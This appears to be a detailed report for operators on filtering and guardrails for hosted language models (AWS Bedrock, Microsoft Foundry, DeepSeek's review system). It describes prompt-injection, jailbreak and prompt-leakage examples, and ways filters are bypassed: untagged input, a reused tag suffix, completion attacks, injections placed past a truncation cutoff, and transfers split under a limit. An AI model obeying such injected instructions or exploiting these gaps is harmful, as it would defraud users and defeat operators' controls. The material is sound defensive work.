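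The filters are only partly secret. AWS sells the same underlying filters to any customer, and the ApplyGuardrail operation runs them without a model, so an attacker with an AWS account could practise on them too. Only the bank's own configuration stays private. AWS could suspend the attacker's account, whereas no one can revoke a copy of the weights.

With an API-only model, an attacker has to test both the model and the filters on live servers. This gives the developer more opportunities to detect jailbreak attempts early and respond, though it doesn't prevent jailbreaks.

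### What hosts switch on by default

Whether a new deployment has a filter depends on the host and on whether the operator picks a catalogue model or uploads weights. The table shows the defaults for Bedrock and several routes on Microsoft Foundry.

| Host and route | Default filter | Can the operator turn it off? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, catalogue or imported models | None until the operator attaches a guardrail | Not applicable | 2026 |
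| Foundry, models Microsoft sells directly | Harmful content, protected material and user prompt attacks | Only with Microsoft's approval | May and June 2026 |
| Foundry, serverless deployments | Hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Yes | June 2026 |
| Foundry, managed compute (classic portal) | None | Not applicable | May 2026 |
| Fireworks on Foundry, catalogue models | Microsoft's default guardrail | The operator can choose another guardrail | May 2026 |
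| Fireworks on Foundry, uploaded weights | The deployment steps include no guardrail setting | Not stated | April 2026 |

Microsoft applies its strictest rules to the models it sells itself. By default, it filters them for prompt injection by users, protected material and four kinds of harmful content. As of June 2026, only approved customers can turn these filters off. A bank that uses one of these models therefore starts with some protection even if nobody on its team has thought about filtering.

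The serverless default is weaker. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* lists filters for four harm categories, which block content at medium severity or above, but no prompt attack filter. Operators can turn off filtering when they deploy the model or later. They can also lose it by accident, because an application that calls the model through any API other than Microsoft's Model Inference API gets no filtering unless the operator adds it separately.

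Operators who upload their own weights get the least help with filtering. Microsoft hosts open and custom models on managed compute in its classic portal, with no built-in content filtering. Operators have to send prompts and responses to Azure AI Content Safety, which they pay for separately, according to Microsoft's catalogue guide. Llama models distilled from R1 can't be imported through Fireworks on Foundry instead, because its import list doesn't include the Llama architecture. A bank that moved such a model from Bedrock to Microsoft's managed compute would have to rebuild its filtering at the same time.

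Fireworks on Foundry applies Microsoft's default guardrail, DefaultV2, to each catalogue model unless the operator selects a different one. For uploaded weights, the instructions in Microsoft's April 2026 guide include setting a deployment name and an amount of computing capacity, but don't mention a guardrail, so the default may not apply. An operator can check by sending a few prompts that DefaultV2 should block.

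A host may list a model in its catalogue without testing how the model behaves. Microsoft states that it does not evaluate the safety of models on Fireworks, and that customers are solely responsible for doing so. In 2026, Microsoft and Hugging Face announced a separate collection of open-weight models that runs on a newer version of managed compute. According to Hugging Face (2026), before adding a model, the companies check its licence, look for executable code, scan the serving software for vulnerabilities and test performance. None of these steps measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

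Operators also need to read the settings carefully. Microsoft's June 2026 overview labels the Low threshold "least restrictive" and the High threshold "most restrictive", but the definitions in the same table show the reverse. Low flags everything from low severity up, while High flags only the worst content. A bank that chose High to get strict filtering would get the loosest setting short of turning the filter off.

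No default can cover denied topics, because the host doesn't know which topics an operator wants its assistant to avoid. For example, even the strictest of these defaults would let the bank's assistant recommend a fund.

### Making a guardrail compulsory

On Bedrock, an application applies a guardrail by naming it in each call to the model, and any other program with permission to use the model can leave the name out. The bank's customer assistant might be fully filtered while an internal script sends prompts to the same student model with no checks. Someone with a stolen access key could do the same.

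AWS offers two ways to close this gap. The older one, from March 2025, uses the access policies that control what each user or program can do in an AWS account. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* explains how to write a policy that allows a model call only if it specifies a particular guardrail. Bedrock rejects any other call with an "access denied" error. The policy can also require a specific version of the guardrail, so that a developer can't substitute a looser draft.

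AWS's example policies for this method cover only "foundation-model" resources, but an imported model has its own resource type. A bank that copied an example unchanged would not require a guardrail for its Llama student. The bank has to add the imported model to the policy and then confirm that Bedrock rejects a call without the guardrail.

Input tags let an application mark which parts of a prompt the guardrail should check, so that it can skip long instructions that the operator wrote and trusts. But a caller can leave harmful text outside the tags, and the guardrail will skip that too. Bedrock still checks the whole response.

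The policy can also break Bedrock's agents and document search, which internally make several model calls, because it rejects any call made without a guardrail. AWS advises using separate roles (sets of permissions) for these services. That fixes the errors but creates a role that can call the model unfiltered, so the bank should not give that role to anything that needs only direct model access.

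With the newer method, an administrator, rather than the caller, chooses a guardrail for an account or a whole organisation, and Bedrock applies it to the prompts and responses of every model call. The organisation-wide version became generally available on 3 April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). To set it up, the administrator creates the guardrail in the organisation's management account and publishes a numbered version, which the other accounts can't edit. A policy then assigns that version to the accounts that must use it.

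If the organisation, the account and the application each specify a guardrail, Bedrock runs all three. Where they overlap, the most restrictive setting applies. A bank could therefore block prompt attacks everywhere and restrict the investment topic only in its customer assistant. The bank pays for each guardrail that runs.

The administrator can close the hole described above by setting Bedrock to ignore input tags. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) recommends this setting, but the sample policy on the same page has the tags set to "honor", so copying it unchanged leaves the hole open. Administrators also have to repeat the setup in every region they want to cover. A typing error that makes the guardrail identifier invalid causes every Bedrock call in the targeted part of the organisation to fail, according to AWS's *Best practices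 for using Amazon Bedrock policies*.

AWS says the enforcement applies to all model calls on Bedrock, which should include calls to imported models. However, according to AWS's August 2026 guide, administrators can limit it to a subset of models. The bank can test whether its student is covered by calling it directly, without naming a guardrail, and sending a prompt that the compulsory guardrail should block.

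When guardrails overlap, Bedrock applies the stricter setting. On Foundry, Microsoft explains, an agent (a model that can use tools) with its own guardrail completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail with that one. A product team could therefore loosen the strict filters a security team set on a model by building an agent with a weaker guardrail on top of it.

Neither company's rules apply outside its own platform. An employee who downloads the student to a laptop or a rented server can use it with no guardrail, whatever the policy on Bedrock. The bank can restrict downloads and keep customer data off those machines, but it can't rely on the host to enforce these restrictions.

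### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In the United States, control of open weights has become part of an argument over Chinese AI. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the two House committees, published their joint report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. They looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

The chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argue that models could be even harder to deal with, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, with nothing to show where it came from. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report makes 12 recommendations,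 including an American open-weight initiative, a list of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The companies' own evidence, reported in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), supports some of this. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, one of which summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American businesses use these models.

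The evidence for lock-in is weaker. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model could take six months, but that model was embedded in a larger system. Managed hosting can make switching easier, because a Bedrock guardrail works with more than one model. The bank could import a different distilled model and keep its filters, though it would have to test them again with the new model.

Hugging Face emphasises that companies can run an open-weight model on infrastructure they control, adapt it to their own data, pay for hardware by the hour and keep a version for as long as they like. Hugging Face has an interest in saying this, as the main public host of open models, but most of these advantages are real. Dombrowski and colleagues, who write about the dangers of open weights, also credit them with large benefits for privacy, customisation and research.

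The privacy argument is strongest when the alternative is the developer's own service. The House committees accept that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The advantage is smaller when the alternative is an API-only model on the same cloud. Microsoft doesn't make customers' prompts available to OpenAI either, although its own staff may read some prompts that its abuse monitoring flags.

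Open weights are also easier to inspect. Researchers could measure what distillation did to Llama 3.3 because they could run both the original and the distilled model. An outsider can send prompts to an API-only model but can't examine its parameters, and may not know when the developer has changed them. But the committees warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

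A company that has downloaded a distilled student model can keep running it without relying on the vendor, but it can't count on getting the next version. The committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

The proposed ban would reduce the government's reliance on Chinese models. It would do little about misuse, because attackers can run private copies without a federal contract. An American alternative would ease concern about dependence on China, but if its weights were open, its developer, like DeepSeek, could not patch or withdraw copies already in circulation.

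## How do prompt-attack filters work, and what do they miss?

A prompt-attack filter checks whether incoming text is an attempt to take control of the model. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* divides these attempts into jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage. Jailbreaks include "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell a model to act as a character with no rules. AWS's example of prompt injection is a customer telling a banking assistant to ignore everything earlier, become a professional chef and explain how to bake a pizza. Prompt leakage means getting the model to reveal its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), for example by asking it to repeat everything above the message.

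A filter for violence or hate would let through a request for a pizza recipe because the recipe is harmless. But a customer who can get the assistant to act as a chef may also be able to get it to act as an investment adviser. Requests to reveal the system prompt look harmless too, but a bank's system prompt might mention the size of payment that triggers a manual review.

Bedrock offers two tiers of filter, Classic and Standard, and only Standard detects prompt leakage. The filter checks only requests, so it misses cases where an ordinary question leads the model to recite its instructions. Operators should therefore keep passwords and other secrets out of the system prompt.

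### From text to a decision

Many prompt-attack filters are classifiers, which are small models trained on examples labelled as attacks or as harmless. The classifier splits the text into tokens and computes two numbers from them, *a* for "attack" and *h* for "harmless". A standard formula turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eʰ)

If *a* is 2 and *h* is 0, the score is 0.88. The application compares the score with a threshold, so it would block this text at a threshold of 0.5 but let it pass at 0.9. A high score means the text resembles the attacks in the training data, but the score doesn't measure how much damage the text could do.

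Bedrock's guardrails have four settings instead of a numerical threshold: None, Low, Medium and High. High filters the most, whereas on Microsoft Foundry it filters the least. Operators can also set the guardrails to detect attacks without blocking them. A bank could do this for a week to see how many genuine customers would have been blocked.

A small change in the threshold can determine whether a filter catches an entire type of attack. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a test of a new detector on 60 prompts made with DrAttack, a method that breaks a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. At the default threshold of 0.25, the detector caught none of them. At 0.03, it caught all 60 and still flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts. At both thresholds, it also caught harmful prompts encoded in Base64 and prompts with strings of nonsense attached.

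These results favor a threshold of 0.03, but an operator has to pick one before seeing the next kind of attack. Its customers may also write more unusual messages than the 2,000 in the test.

### Marking the user's words

A prompt-attack filter has to distinguish the operator's text from the user's, as AWS's banking example shows. In the system prompt, the operator tells the model that it is a polite, kind and helpful banking assistant. The attacker tells it that it is a chemistry expert and asks for the steps to make sulfuric acid. Both passages start by assigning the model a role, so a filter that processed them as one block of text could misclassify the bank's own instructions as an attack and block every customer.

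The application therefore wraps the customer's message in input tags, which are XML tags with a reserved name. In AWS's example, the tags surround only the chemistry message.

For InvokeModel calls, Bedrock filters prompt attacks only if the prompt contains these tags. Without tags, the other filters still check the whole prompt, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, so missing tags are easy to overlook. For example, a bank that tests its guardrail with an untagged violent request will see Bedrock block it, and may conclude that the attack filter works too.

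The rule matters especially for imported models, because operators often assemble their prompts by hand. For the Llama student, the bank's code might join four pieces into one string: a marker that opens the user's turn, the bank's instructions, the customer's question, and a marker that opens the model's turn. The tags have to go immediately around the question. A developer who copies the prompt template from the model's download page won't get the tags, because they are specific to Bedrock.

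Tags copied from an InvokeModel application won't work with Converse, another Bedrock API, where a field in the request marks the text to check.

The tag name ends in a suffix of up to 20 letters and digits, which the application sets. AWS recommends a new random suffix for every request. If the suffix never changed, a customer who learned it could type the closing tag, and Bedrock would not check anything the customer wrote after it.

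Hand-built prompts have a similar weakness in the markers that separate turns. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes "completion" attacks, in which the attacker writes a fake model response followed by a new instruction. The fake response is more convincing if it includes the real markers, so the bank should remove them from customers' messages before building the prompt.

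The pizza message is a good test of the finished application because its subject is harmless, so a harmful-content filter should not block it. The bank should repeat the test if an administrator has set a compulsory guardrail to ignore tags, because attack filtering on InvokeModel normally depends on those tags.

### Documents and tool results

Tagging only the customer's message leaves indirect injections unchecked. AWS's guide to tagging suggests that operators may not need to check search results from trusted documentation, and skipping that check saves money and time. Skipping it is reasonable for a fee guide that only bank staff can edit.

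A customer's transaction history is riskier, even though it comes from the bank's own database, because anyone who sends the customer a small payment can write the payment reference. If the assistant reads the history, an instruction hidden in that reference enters the prompt. The useful test is whether an outsider could have written any of the text, wherever the bank stores it.

| Text entering the prompt | Who can write it | Check for attacks? |
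|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The bank | No |
| Customer's current message | The customer | Yes |
| Earlier turns | The customer and the model | Yes, unless the application has already checked them |
| Fee guide | Bank staff | No, if only staff can edit it |
| Transaction history | Partly anyone who sends a payment | Yes |
| Uploaded PDF or email | Possibly a stranger | Yes |
| Web page returned by a tool | The website's owner, and sometimes its visitors | Yes |

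Agents need checks in more places because a guardrail attached to the model does not sit between the agent and its tools, as AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains. The post adds three checks using Strands, a software kit for building agents. The first screens incoming messages before the model runs. The second screens the parameters the agent is about to pass to a tool and cancels the call if the guardrail flags them. The third screens what the tool returns and replaces flagged content with an error message.

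The sample code for the last checkpoint probably misses injections because it submits the tool's result as "output". Bedrock then applies the guardrail's rules for model responses, but AWS's configuration format gives the prompt-attack filter a strength only for inputs. An operator worried about instructions hidden in web pages can submit those pages as input instead and test whether the filter catches a planted injection.

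Another gap in the code is that the parameter check examines only plain strings. If a payment tool takes a list of transfers, the check skips the text inside that list.

### Separate scores for each step

On 16 June 2026, AWS released InvokeGuardrailChecks, an API better suited to agents (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026)). An application can call it at any point, including before a tool runs and after the tool returns a result. The operator doesn't have to create a guardrail first and can choose different checks for each step. For example, an assistant could check a web page for prompt injections and its own response for account numbers.

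AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that the API gives jailbreaks, injections and leakage separate scores from 0 to 1, and that the operator sets the thresholds. The bank could use a low injection threshold before a step that moves money and a higher one before a step that looks up branch opening hours. False alarms would then be most common before money moves, when a mistake would do the most harm and asking the customer to confirm is easiest to justify.

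But the API never blocks anything itself, so if a developer records the score and forgets to act on it, the attack goes through. The application also needs a plan for when the check fails. AWS's *Using the API* lists errors for exceeded quotas and temporary outages, and recommends retrying after a delay. If the retries fail too, the bank must either stop the task or continue without the check.

Each message sent to the API has a role that identifies its source. AWS's *Concepts* lists three roles (system, user and assistant) and none for tools. "User" is the closest fit for a web page written by an outsider, though AWS defines that role as input from the end user. The bank should test whether the filter still catches injections in tool results labeled "user".

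On 29 November 2026, AWS announced a preview of session-aware checks, which the news site AiSeek summarised in *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026). The application sends its system prompt and the earlier turns, and Bedrock selects the parts relevant to the current turn. This should help with attacks built up over several turns or hidden in tool results.

Context should also reduce false alarms. A programmer might tell a coding agent to ignore generated files, or a bank customer might write, "Ignore my last message, I meant the savings account." Both are ordinary instructions, but they resemble injections when read without context.

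The preview includes a second check, for security threats. It examines users' prompts and the agent's tool calls for connections to known malicious addresses, commands that could expose credentials, and attempts to gain extra privileges. The application can respond by stopping the call, asking the user to confirm it, or logging it.

AWS limits the preview to approved customers in two US regions, so most operators can't use these checks yet. Its announcement gave no detection or false alarm rates, so operators with access will need to measure those rates themselves.

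### How much detectors catch

The most useful evidence on indirect injection comes from *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), in which Liu tested 15 downloadable detectors on the kind of text that agents receive from tools. The tests used simulated agent tasks from AgentDojo, which covers areas such as banking and travel, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

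Both sets come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without an AI model and recorded the results, so all of them were known to be harmless. Liu then planted injections in the data and ran the same calls again. Any result that changed contained an injection. A third test set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and coding questions with attacks inserted.

The first two columns of figures below use each detector's default threshold. For the last three, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless texts.

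| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
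| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A detector's score on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its score on another. PIGuard caught nearly every BIPIA injection but almost none from AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which probably explains its high score there. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. This gave it no advantage inside tool results, where it caught 52.1% of the attacks that used those instructions and 55.8% of the rest.

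Liu's search found no overlap between Horizon-Labs's training data and the test sets, but its developers had trained it on text resembling agents' inputs, and it led on both agent benchmarks. The lesson for a bank is to look for a detector trained on the form of text its assistant reads. An assistant that queries an account database handles text much like τ-bench's. One that reads customers' emails is closer to BIPIA, where Horizon-Labs missed more than six in ten injections.

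False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that flagged many harmless results on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other. PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a banking tool's confirmation that a password had been updated, so an application using PIGuard would have stopped a harmless task.

Small error rates also add up over a task. If an agent makes ten tool calls per task and the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless results, independently each time, it will interrupt almost 10% of tasks.

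Liu chose each 1% threshold using the same harmless texts that appeared in the test, which inflates the detectors' scores. In τ-bench, the injections appeared only in product names, so the perfect score there applies to a narrow case. The figures don't cover Bedrock's own filter. A bank could measure that filter by running harmless results from its own tools through InvokeGuardrailChecks, finding the threshold that flags 1% of them, and then testing that threshold on results with planted injections.

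*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) also found that prompt-attack classifiers did considerably worse on a dataset left out of training entirely than on examples from datasets used in training. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor discloses where the classifier's training data came from.

**Long inputs.** *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a much worse result for Prompt Guard 2 than Liu does. The detector flagged none of 19 bundles of files used in attacks on agents, although it flagged all three obvious jailbreak strings included as a check. It gave every bundle a score of at least 0.991 for "harmless", so a slightly lower threshold for flagging would not have helped.

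However, the test joined the files in each bundle and cut the text off after 512 tokens, so the detector may never have received some of the attacks. Liu split long inputs when a detector's instructions called for it. An operator should also split long documents and check every piece, because otherwise an attacker can place the injection after the cutoff.

**General models as filters.** An operator can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is an attack. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a company that sells filters, compared 33 systems of both kinds in *BELLS-O*. Their jailbreak set has 6,406 prompts, made by disguising 620 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones with 13 techniques. These include role-play, translation into languages that models know less well, and burying the request among cooking questions.

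The general models had a higher median detection rate than the dedicated detectors on three of four jailbreak datasets, and a lower median false positive rate. They were slower, and the API-only models from leading developers cost ten to a hundred times as much. On prompt injection, the two best dedicated detectors performed better than the general models. A bank might therefore run a small injection detector on every tool result and send only suspicious customer messages to a general model.

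Liu's results agree on injection. Liu gave two general-purpose models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the user's request along with each tool result, and asked whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the models caught 54 to 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, less than the best dedicated detectors caught.

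Gudiño-Rosero tested filters on a system that helps groups find common ground. A model reads roughly five opinions on a question, such as whether Scotland should leave the UK, and writes a consensus statement. The attack replaces one opinion with an injection. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the statements with no defence, the position in the statement changed 57.9% of the time.

The best filter was gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI that labels text according to a written policy. It flagged 99.3% of the injections and none of the genuine opinions. The system deleted whatever the filter flagged, but the rate of changed positions fell only to 47.7%.

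Fewer than 1% of injections got through, so missed injections can't explain most of the remaining errors. The Llama model was probably bad at working out the majority opinion even without an attack, which removing attacks wouldn't fix. Converting the opinions into structured summaries lowered the rate to 41.6%, and training the model to count the opinions before writing lowered it to 20.2%.

The 99.3% is also a best case, because the policy given to gpt-oss-safeguard described the kinds of injection in the test, and all the injections came from 40 templates in readable English. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, did much worse, but the test counted a detection only when Qwen3Guard placed the text in its fixed "jailbreak" category. An instruction to favour one side of a debate doesn't clearly belong there, so the result is weak evidence of how well Qwen3Guard detects actual jailbreaks.

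**Filters on hosted platforms.** Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the guardrails built into AI platforms and found that their effectiveness varied widely. The most sensitive ones often blocked harmless queries, especially code-review requests. An internal coding assistant may therefore need a looser setting than a customer chatbot, or at least a test on the company's own code. Palo Alto Networks sells AI security products, so it has an interest in showing weaknesses in the built-in filters.

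### Limiting what a compromised model can do

Adaptive attackers, who keep changing their text until it works, defeat published detectors far more often than the attacks in fixed test sets do. Defenders reply that a system should remain safe when the filter fails. AWS calls the prompt-attack filter essential in its guidance on agents, but warns operators not to rely on prompts and guardrails alone.

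The main alternative to filtering is to restrict what the assistant can do. Suppose a payment reference contains a hidden instruction to send $5,000 to a new account, and the filter misses it. If the assistant can only read account data, it can't make the payment. If it needs to make payments, the bank's payment system can accept only payees the customer has already saved and require the customer to confirm each transfer. These restrictions work however the attacker words the injection, and they matter more when a distilled model is easier to inject than the model it came from.

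AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, has a policy feature that controls which actions an agent may take. Since June 2026, this feature has also been able to run guardrail checks on each tool's inputs and outputs (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026)). The checks run at a gateway between the agent and its tools, so developers don't have to add them to each agent separately.

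AWS Greenlight blocks tool calls that violate a company's policies (Pogorelec, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, December 2026). It uses automated reasoning, which applies logical rules to a proposed action instead of estimating how suspicious some text looks. A rule such as "no transfer above $1,000 without confirmation" has a definite answer for every transfer, so an attacker has no score to push below a threshold.

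The bank still has to write the right rules. A limit of $1,000 per transfer won't stop six transfers of $900 unless another rule covers the total. Restrictions on tools also don't control what the assistant tells the customer, so an injected instruction could still make it describe a fraudulent payment as genuine.

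## How much does content moderation add, on the prompt and on the answer?

Content moderation checks for harmful text, whether or not anyone has attacked the model, and it helps most when the model itself refuses few harmful requests. In DeepSeek's tests, moderation cut the share of R1's responses that were unsafe from 25.2% to 8.5% on plain questions about risky subjects, and from 85.9% to 4.3% when the questions came with a jailbreak. It also blocked some questions that R1 answered safely without it. DeepSeek did not run this test on its distilled models, and the filters operators can use with those models vary widely.

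### Harm categories and strength settings

Bedrock's content filter has five harm categories. The descriptions below condense AWS's definitions in *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, and the examples are messages the bank's assistant might receive.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | Attacks on people over an identity such as race, religion or disability | A complaint that blames immigrants for long queues |
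| Insults | Demeaning, mocking or bullying language | A customer calls the assistant an idiot |
| Sexual | Sexual interest, activity or arousal | A sexual message to the assistant |
| Violence | Glorifying or threatening physical harm | A threat against branch staff |
| Misconduct | Seeking or giving information about crime, fraud or harming people | A request for a phishing email |

The filter rates its confidence that a text belongs to each category as None, Low, Medium or High. The operator picks a strength, which determines which ratings are blocked. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Low strength blocks only text rated High, Medium strength also blocks text rated Medium, and High strength blocks everything except text rated None.

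These ratings measure confidence, not severity. "Idiot" is plainly an insult, so even Low strength may block that message. A veiled threat against a branch manager is more serious but might get only a Low rating for violence, and Medium strength would then let it through. Bedrock allows different strengths for prompts and responses. The bank could turn off the insults filter for prompts, so that angry customers still get help, and set it to High for responses.

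OpenAI's moderation service returns an overall flag, plus a score and a yes-or-no result for each category, as *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes.

Any fixed list of categories has gaps. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to download Netflix shows without paying. A guard model (a model trained to judge whether text is safe) will probably let this request through if its categories don't include copyright. Other guard models, including RSafe, take a written policy as input along with the text, so the operator can add a rule about copyright without retraining the model. Operators can use the same kind of model to restrict topics.

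### Checking the prompt and checking the answer

A guard usually checks the prompt alone first, then the prompt and answer together (Zheng and colleagues). Blocking a bad prompt avoids generating an answer, but the prompt alone may not show what the user wants. A customer who asks how scammers persuade people to read out security codes could be a worried pensioner or a scammer. *IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) handles such cases with four levels instead of two: completely unharmful, borderline unharmful, borderline harmful and completely harmful. Its guard refuses only completely harmful prompts and rewrites borderline harmful ones to remove the dangerous reading, so the pensioner could still get advice on spotting the scam.

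The largest version of this guard missed 1.2% of harmful prompts and refused no harmless ones. However, Shen and colleagues counted a harmless prompt as refused only if their guard rated it completely harmful, while they counted any wrong label against the other guards. They also trained their guard on data from the same sources as four of the six benchmarks. Rewriting borderline prompts is promising, but these scores don't show how much better it is than blocking.

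Checking the answer involves less guesswork, because the text shows whether the model explained how to recognise the scam or wrote a script for deceiving pensioners. Each correct block also removes something the user would otherwise have received, whereas some of the requests a prompt filter correctly blocks are ones the model would have refused anyway. However, the operator has already paid for the answer by the time it is checked. Bedrock's check also leaves out separate blocks of reasoning, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

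Guards don't necessarily catch more harmful answers than harmful prompts, even though answers contain more evidence. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports tests in finance, medicine and law. The table shows the share of harmful items that one guard, Aegis-Guard-D, caught at two thresholds.

| Harmless items flagged | All prompts | All answers | Finance prompts | Finance answers | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
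| 1% | 43.5% | 34.0% | 31.4% | 30.8% | 18.1% |
| 5% | 75.4% | 69.4% | 77.1% | 77.7% | 54.3% |

In finance, accepting 5% false alarms instead of 1% more than doubled the guard's catches. Checking both the prompt and the answer also helps. At the stricter threshold, the two checks together would stop about 63% of harmful exchanges if their mistakes were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because a prompt that hides its purpose well may lead to an answer that hides it too.

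### DeepSeek's risk control system

DeepSeek's own service uses a word list and a model that applies a policy. After each round of conversation, the system compares the user's message with a list of terms common in ethical and safety matters. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 in a review prompt.

V3 then checks the response against eleven written standards. It writes an analysis and lists the number of each standard the response breaks, or −1 if it breaks none. The system uses this result to decide whether to withdraw the conversation. Since the review comes after the response, the user may already have seen some of the response.

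The first standard, on manipulation, requires V3 to check for jailbreaks, role-play and leading questions, and to flag unsafe content even when it carries a disclaimer. The other standards cover local law, universal values, abusive language, panic and social division, illegal activity, public morals and self-harm, prohibited technical information, private data, false promises of service, and risky advice.

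DeepSeek recommends that developers who deploy R1 build a similar system, and it published the review prompt in full. The bank would have to edit the prompt before using it. One standard lists sending emails and transferring files among the things an assistant can't do, so V3 might flag a bank assistant that can do them. Another forbids unverified guidance on high-risk investments, but the bank wants no investment advice at all. DeepSeek describes the word list but doesn't include it with the prompt, so the bank would need its own.

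DeepSeek tested the system on its set of 1,120 Chinese and English questions covering 28 kinds of risk. GPT-4o labelled each response as unsafe, safe (relevant and with suitable cautions) or a rejection. For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. The last column below shows what remains after subtracting unsafe responses and rejections.

| Test | Model | Unsafe, without → with the system | Rejected | Answered safely |
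|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | R1 | 25.2% → 8.5% | 5.6% → 27.3% | 69.2% → 64.2% |
| Plain questions | V3 | 17.6% → 5.3% | 8.1% → 25.4% | 74.3% → 69.3% |
| Jailbreaks | R1 | 85.9% → 4.3% | 1.9% → 87.3% | 12.2% → 8.4% |
| Jailbreaks | V3 | 36.4% → 2.3% | 8.9% → 46.5% | 54.7% → 51.2% |

On plain questions, the system removed two thirds of R1's unsafe responses. Rejections rose by 21.7 percentage points while unsafe responses fell by 16.7, so at least 5 points of the extra rejections, or nearly a quarter, replaced safe answers. With jailbreaks, that share was only about 4%, because R1 without the system had complied with almost every request.

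The system left fewer unsafe responses to jailbroken questions than to plain ones. Jailbreak templates are probably easier to notice, since they tend to be long and full of suspicious instructions, and V3's first standard includes an instruction to look for them. An attacker who writes a new prompt in ordinary language might succeed more often than these fixed templates did.

The effect also depended on the kind of harm. R1's unsafe responses about illegal activity fell by more than three quarters, from 28.9% to 6.6%, while those about discrimination fell by just over half, from 19.7% to 9.1%. A word list would tend to produce this difference, because prejudice often lacks the recognisable vocabulary of crime. DeepSeek's figures don't show which stage missed the remaining cases.

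**HarmBench.** The most dramatic gain without a jailbreak came on HarmBench, where a higher score means more safe responses.

| Model and text judged | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| R1, reasoning trace and answer | 35.0% | 89.3% |
| R1, answer only | 58.0% | 96.3% |
| V3 | 67.0% | 96.0% |

R1's average score over six safety benchmarks also rose, from 85.9% to 95.0%. The whole rise comes from HarmBench, because DeepSeek gives only one score for each of the other five benchmarks and uses it in both averages. The averages therefore add no evidence that the system helps beyond HarmBench.

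Copyright makes the HarmBench gain hard to interpret. R1 lost points for agreeing to write out song lyrics, and a filter that blocks such requests raises the score without making anyone safer from fraud or violence. DeepSeek doesn't report how much of the gain came from copyright. None of the eleven standards explicitly mentions copyright, so V3 would have to block lyrics under a broader rule, such as the one on local law. Copyright affects the 1,120-question set less, because intellectual property is only a small part of it.

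DeepSeek also counted every automatic refusal by a filter as a safe response. Under that rule, a filter that blocked every prompt would score 100%. The test that reports rejection rates separately is therefore more useful, but all its questions concern risky subjects. DeepSeek doesn't report how often the system withdraws an ordinary conversation, which is what the bank would most need to know before copying the system.

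### What a word list never sends for review

V3 can't catch anything that the word list doesn't flag. The share of harmful conversations the system catches is therefore the share the list flags multiplied by the share of those that V3 recognises. If the list flags 80% and V3 recognises 95% of them, the system catches 76%. If V3 recognised all of them, the system would still catch only 80%.

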